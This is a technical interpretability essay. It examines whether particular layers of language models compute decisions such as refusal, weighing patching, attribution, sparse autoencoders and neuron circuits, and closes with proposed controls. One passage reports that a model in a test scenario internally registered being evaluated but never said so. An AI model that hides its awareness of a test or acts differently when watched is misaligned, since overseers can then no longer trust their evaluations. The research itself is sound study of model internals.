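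All three models are small by current standards, and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so a single layer covers nearly the whole reported range. The depth probably also varies with the task. In Gurnee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, changing an intermediate value still altered the answer at about 79% depth.

The swaps concern the next token, so they show when the model chooses a token rather than when it decides on a whole reply. If the threshold holds more widely, that choice is often fixed with about a third of the layers left. This is earlier than a strict version of the two-part view predicts, although the last layers could still adjust how confident the model is.

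A threshold in a patching experiment also depends on which token the researcher patches. For the prompts "The capital of Germany is" and "The capital of France is", the residual stream at "is" is identical before the first layer, so swapping it there changes nothing. The swap starts to work only after attention has brought information about the country to that token. Swapping the state at "Germany" in an early layer replaces the country itself and should flip the answer, but a swap in a late layer has no effect because "is" has already copied the information it needs. The same model would therefore seem to settle the answer early or late depending on the token patched.

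### Earlier in the layers or earlier in the text

The main problem with all the timetables above is that "before" can mean two things. A decision can come before a word because it sits in a lower layer at the same token, or because the model made it many tokens earlier and attention carried it forward. The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku was early in the second sense, since it was already present at the line break.

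Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a place where the decision regularly seems to come before the choice of words. In the transcripts, the word "Assistant" and a colon mark the start of the model's turn. Anthropic's researchers read the model's activations at that colon because "the model often stores information relevant to its forthcoming response" there. The colon carries almost no meaning, so nearly everything of interest in those activations must have come from earlier tokens.

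In one test scenario, a fictional company told the model to include sponsors' products in its cooking advice without disclosing the sponsorship. At the colon, the output of a tool that translates activations into text described an evaluation of the assistant's integrity, but the model's replies never mentioned a test. The tool's output can include false details, but across these scenarios 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, and in most of those cases the model did not mention it. The tool detected such awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions.

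Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found something similar with directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A direction's activity at the colon before the reply predicted its activity in the reply. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the directions' activity at the colon changed with the dose, although the number had appeared several words earlier. They generally measured these directions at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where they found that it represents the emotion that will influence the coming tokens. The directions did not stay active to track anyone's emotional state, but the model can still track it by attending to earlier tokens.

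One of their experiments shows that steering a model at earlier tokens can affect a choice it makes later in the text. They asked the model to choose between two activities, labelled A and B, for each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. They then steered the middle layers with an emotion direction, but only at the tokens that named certain activities. The "blissful" direction raised those activities by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual scale, a gain of 212 points would mean that the model picks an activity about 77% of the time instead of 50%.

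The researchers did not steer the token where the model gave its answer, so attention must have carried the effect there from the steered tokens. Each activity also appeared under both letters, so a general push towards A or B can't explain the result. As with the strategy in the gambling task, the preference was separate from the token that expressed it, but here part of the separation was between token positions.

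The token position that researchers choose can change the depth at which a decision seems to appear. Suppose a 40-layer model receives the request for a forged doctor's note, and "decline" first becomes readable at layer 24 of the last prompt token, 60% of the way up. Twenty words later, the reply contains "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Those words are now part of the model's input, so a probe at this later position might detect a refusal by layer 4, 10% of the way up. The probe would be picking up the refusal already in the text, rather than a decision that had moved to an earlier layer.

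The studies of refusal and sycophancy measured mainly at or near the end of the prompt, while Du and colleagues measured at tokens that could be hundreds of words into the model's reasoning. This makes their percentages less comparable than they look, even on a common scale. To separate the order of layers from the order of tokens, researchers would have to vary both. They could replace the end-of-prompt state in one layer at a time, leave the opening words of the reply unchanged, and see whether the rest of the reply still switches from declining to complying. If it does, later tokens still depend on a decision stored at the end of the prompt. If it doesn't, the model may be relying on the words it has already written, or on copies of the decision stored at later tokens.

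## Can attribution assign a role to a layer?

Attribution and steering usually support claims such as "this feature at layer 20 matters for refusal". The view that decisions are computed in middle layers requires a stronger claim, that certain layers compute the decision. A feature can matter at a layer that doesn't compute the decision, and in some of these cases the computation appears to happen at the wrong depth.

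### Presence and computation

Suppose layer 12 of a 32-layer model writes 5 units along a "decline" direction, and layers 13 to 20 neither read nor change it. An SAE at layer 20 could still find the direction, and steering there would still work, but neither result would show which layer wrote it. Attribution has the same limitation. Layers 13 to 20 pass on any small change along the direction unaltered, so the gradient is the same after each layer from 12 to 20, and attribution gives the feature the same score at all nine. OpenAI's case studies applied attribution at a single middle layer, so they can't distinguish a layer that writes a feature from one that only passes it on.

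To find the layer that wrote the signal, a researcher can measure how much each layer's attention and MLP add along the direction. In this example, layer 12 would add 5 units and the next eight layers none. But this measurement finds only the last step. If layer 8 detected that the request was harmful and layer 12 merely converted that result into "decline", saying that layer 12 made the decision would be misleading.

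Transcoders are the usual answer to this problem, and Ameisen and colleagues chose them over SAEs so that they could trace direct interactions between features. But their cross-layer transcoders can still assign a computation to the wrong layer. A feature that reads the residual stream at layer 5 can help reconstruct the MLP output at layer 10, so it may reproduce in one step what the model does in two. The computation would then appear to happen earlier than it does.

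Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement for the MLPs may use different mechanisms from the original model. To check, they perturbed features in the original model, and the effects generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. This is good evidence that the features influence one another roughly as the graphs show, but weaker evidence about exact layers.

### When the gradient is flat

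A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from the effect of removing a feature altogether. Suppose a middle layer contains a sigmoid gate, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

On one prompt the input is 6, and its baseline is 0. The true change in the gate's output and the gradient's estimate of it are

true change = σ(6) − σ(0) = 0.9975 − 0.5 ≈ 0.50

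estimate = σ′(6) × (6 − 0) ≈ 0.0025 × 6 ≈ 0.015

The gate is almost fully open at 6, so a small change in its input has hardly any effect. This is called saturation.

Now suppose a feature at layer 10 supplies the gate's input, a feature at layer 20 carries its output, and each unit of output adds 10 to the model's refusal score. Returning either feature to its baseline lowers the score by about 5. But attribution gives the feature at layer 20 a score of about 5 and the one at layer 10 about 0.15. A researcher who added up attribution by layer would conclude that refusal depends on what happens after the gate. Steering the layer 10 feature upwards would seem to confirm this mistake, because the gate can't open much further and the refusal score would barely change.

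Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the baseline and the actual value. With enough points, the estimate for the gate converges on the true value of 0.50. With five evenly spaced points starting at the baseline, the estimate is 0.65, which is much closer than 0.015.

Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as a straight line fitted to the current prompt. For the gate, a line from the baseline to the actual value has a slope of 0.50/6, or about 0.083, and multiplying that by 6 recovers the full change of 0.50.

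Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that relevance propagation needs a further correction in modern MLPs, which multiply two values. If the values are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but multiplying each value by its gradient credits each with 12, for a total of 24. Halving the gradient restores the correct total. Without this correction, credit would double at every such MLP, and a path through five of them would count 32 times. Early features would look too important, which is the opposite of the error that saturation causes.

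Relevance propagation, like Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it assigns little relevance to a feature whose main effect is to change where the model attends. In the graph for the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" had little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention. The unknown-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues studied reduces later heads' attention to a name, so this kind of attribution would probably underrate it too.

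### The same model, two depth profiles

The choice between these methods has a large effect in practice. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared integrated gradients with relevance propagation on five models of up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice science questions and identifying which of two people receives an object. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's attention heads and MLP blocks by attribution and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the heads and blocks kept in at least half of the examples.

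The two methods' scores for the same example correlated only weakly (0.36 on average). Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the parts found in either one, less than the 56% overlap between integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks.

Most circuits leaned towards later layers, but integrated gradients drew more on early layers than relevance propagation did. With integrated gradients, the top 1% of parts came mostly from early and middle layers, while larger circuits were spread more evenly across layers. The main exception was addition in the two Gemma models, where the top 1% lay mostly in the last few layers. A researcher could therefore report different depths for the same task, model and prompts by changing only the attribution method or the cutoff.

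Researchers can use attribution to shortlist features and then test them by intervening, and its estimates held up well in Guo and colleagues' ablations. But confirming the shortlisted features doesn't show that earlier layers contributed little, because attribution never shortlists a feature hidden by saturation.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

SAE features also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small model. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed.

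Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 42% of the features met this standard. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, each with 131,000 features, shared 30% of their features.

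Many of the unmatched features still had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. If a late layer's SAE has no feature for declining, an SAE trained on that layer with a different seed might have one.

The overlap was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers but lower in the earlier layers and the last one. This makes it harder to compare layers, because a feature list from the middle of the model would be more reproducible than one from the end. A researcher might then conclude that a layer's contents are less meaningful when the method is only less reliable there.

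### Dictionaries that change with size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes, including eight for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they contained information it had missed. Others overlapped with features it already had and could only replace them.

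Researchers have trained SAEs on the feature directions of other SAEs. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Larger SAEs can therefore split a model's concepts into smaller pieces, but they can also combine several concepts into one feature, since activating one feature is sparser than activating three.

The size of an SAE could affect whether a layer appears to separate deciding from wording. Suppose a layer separately represents two decisions, declining and complying, and three tones, formal, apologetic and blunt. A small SAE could learn five features and use two at a time. A larger one could learn six combinations, such as "apologetic refusal", and use one at a time. A researcher using the small SAE would report that the layer separates decision from tone, while one using the larger SAE would report that the same layer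 combines them.

### Why unstable features may not matter much

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of SAEs on this point in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared, using a looser test that compared only the features' directions. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

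Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to occupy the same region of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions changed. Each SAE seems to divide up that region differently.

Unstable features more often concerned the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. An SAE's list of abstract features is therefore more trustworthy than its list of fragments and punctuation. This lends some support to the claim that some layers represent broad properties of a reply, but it also means that counting word-like features is a poor way to compare layers.

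Instability generally fell with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, though some Pythia models did not follow this pattern. Paulo and Belrose also found lower overlap in Pythia's last layer. These results suggest that researchers can't assume one correction will work for every model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that SAEs can function similarly without reproducible features.

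### What the SAE leaves out

The share of activation variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct can vary greatly with depth. On Li and Subramani's task prompts, the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22 of 26. A search for a decision at layer 22 with this SAE therefore covers less than half of the variance there.

Unexplained variance doesn't measure causal importance, because a small part of an activation can control the output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which introduced circuits made of SAE features, Samuel Marks and colleagues found that removing SAE errors did much more damage in the residual stream than in MLP and attention outputs. This shows that the errors matter, but not how much each layer contributes.

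Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tests more directly what gets lost between layers by predicting how a change would affect SAE features two layers later. Predictions that passed only through the SAE features of the layer in between had an error of 0.88, where 1 is no better than predicting no change. Keeping the whole residual stream reduced the error to 0.05. Leaving out the intermediate SAE's reconstruction error therefore removed almost all of the predictable effect.

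Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by including errors as separate nodes in their graphs, which then reproduce the model's output exactly on the given prompt. Readers can see how much influence comes from an error but can't trace it further back, because error nodes have no inputs. If an early decision reaches layer 20 through parts of the stream that the features don't capture, the decision will seem to start at layer 20 in the graph.

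### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons avoid several of these problems because they are part of the model. They need no separate training, so they don't depend on an SAE's random seed, and they leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be about as small as circuits made of SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 200 neurons were enough to account almost fully for the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

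They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution identified 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| Group of neurons | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0 and 5 | 0–16% |
| Texas | 6 and 21 | 19–66% |
| The concept of a state | 0 to 21 | 0–66% |
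| The concept of a capital | 3 to 20 | 9–63% |
| "Say a capital" | 17 to 23 | 53–72% |
| "Say Austin" | 30 and 31 | 94–97% |

The last two rows closely match the two-part view. Neurons that favour any capital are in layers just above the middle, and neurons that favour one particular name are in the last two layers. Steering supported the labels for every group except the concept of a state. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Turning one "say a capital" neuron up or down could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

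This is only one worked example, and the researchers chose neurons whose descriptions fitted the groups that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Also, "say a capital" is a type of next word, not a disposition such as declining.

The division is less clean in Li and Subramani's broader comparison. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits lay deeper than circuits of heads and MLP blocks in nearly all of their 30 combinations of model and task. Their tasks had short, known answers, so a concentration in late layers might reflect the choice of answer. It is weak evidence about where a model decides how to behave.

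### Graphs that change at a cutoff

Attribution graphs add another source of error when they connect SAE features at one layer to those at the next. Many SAEs keep only the K largest activities, and Li shows that this can make the predictions of a gradient-based graph wrong. In an invented example with K = 2, three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the SAE keeps the first two. Removing a feature at the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8, so the SAE now keeps the third feature instead of the second. The second feature's activity falls from 3.0 to zero, and the third's rises from zero to 2.9. A standard graph would predict that the second feature's activity falls by only 0.2.

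Li removed single features from five public pairs of these SAEs in small Pythia models, with each pair covering two consecutive layers. The removal changed which features the next SAE kept in 74% to 89% of cases. On the main pair, the standard graph's median error was 0.74 on the same scale as before. A new version that updates all the scores and then selects features again cut this to 0.12.

The problem depends heavily on the type of SAE and the size of the change. The standard graph's error was only 0.08 with a ReLU SAE, whose activations fall smoothly to zero. When Li reduced features by 10% instead of removing them, the error was 0.02 for the main pair.

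The new graph, though more accurate, was also worse than the standard one at predicting what the model would do. Li put each graph's predictions back into the model and measured the change in its preference between verb forms. The average error was 0.15 for the standard graph, 0.24 for a prediction of no change and 0.29 for the new graph. The features that enter and leave have large calculated effects, but the SAE's error term changes in the opposite direction and cancels much of them.

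Links between features at neighbouring layers therefore partly reflect the SAE's selection rule. This matters for claims that a decision forms at one layer and a word follows from it at the next. It doesn't affect Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution, which runs from a feature to the completion without passing through another SAE.

### Parts that every task needs

A layer can be essential to one behaviour because it is essential to almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani tested this by removing each task's circuit and comparing the damage with the damage from removing another task's circuit.

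| Unit and attribution method | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance propagation | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance propagation | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

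The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from one example to the next, but removing the circuit for addition harmed other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were specific to a task, but few neurons recurred across its examples. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

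Features can recur across examples without determining the model's answer. In a task where the model names the person who receives an object, removing the 256 SAE features common to many examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right person vary between examples. Similarly, features that recur across harmful requests might represent the format of those prompts rather than a decision to refuse.

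Overlap between tasks may also be real. Li and Subramani suggest that models could learn general-purpose operations and reuse them. This would fit a staged view in which middle layers process meaning for every task, but it would then be wrong to describe their role as deciding to refuse. Li and Subramani also note that their results apply less directly to interventions on a direction in activation space, and most of the evidence on refusal comes from such interventions.

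### Finding a layer and changing it

Earlier work on editing facts also found a gap between locating something and controlling it. In 2022, researchers traced factual knowledge to MLPs in middle layers by corrupting a prompt and restoring the model's state one layer at a time. They then edited facts by changing weights in those layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that this tracing poorly predicted which layer would be best to edit.

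The tracing may still be right, because an edit can work by overriding a fact after the model has retrieved it, so the best place to edit need not be where the model stores it. But successful steering or editing at a middle layer therefore can't confirm that the layer normally does the job. Li and Subramani's results suggest another difficulty, since changing an MLP block that many tasks use may have effects well beyond the intended one.

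Compensation by later layers, which McGrath and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues studied, causes a related problem. If an early layer adds 10 units to a signal and a later neuron cancels 4 of them, the early layer has a direct effect of 10 and a total effect of 6. Both are correct measures of the layer, and gradients can estimate either one. Arora and colleagues get direct effects by stopping the gradient at the MLPs in between. The two effects should differ most for early layers, which have more layers after them, so readers can learn little from a depth profile unless they know which effect it measures.

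### Controls for a claim about layers

Suppose a researcher claims that layers 20 to 28 of a 48-layer model decide whether to decline a request. The following controls would address the main alternatives:

- Measure what the attention and MLP of each layer add to the "decline" signal, as well as how much the stream already contains. Repeat this at several token positions.
- Cover all 48 layers with SAEs of the same size and sparsity. Report the unexplained part at each layer, and test what happens when it changes.
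- Ablate a sample of features from every layer, including some with attribution scores near zero, since saturation could have hidden them. Compare the depth profile under at least two attribution methods and several cutoffs.
- Repeat the analysis with another seed and a larger SAE, and with a copy of the model whose weights are random. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on such a copy could still receive high interpretability scores, although few of their features reappeared across seeds.
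- Remove random parts of the same number and type, and parts that matter for unrelated tasks.
- Run each ablation twice, once with later layers free to respond and once with their outputs held fixed. The difference shows how much they compensate.
- Grade whole replies for whether they decline and, among those that do, for how they word it. If the claim is right, changing what layers 20 to 28 add should affect the first measure much more than the second, and changing what the last few layers add should do the reverse.
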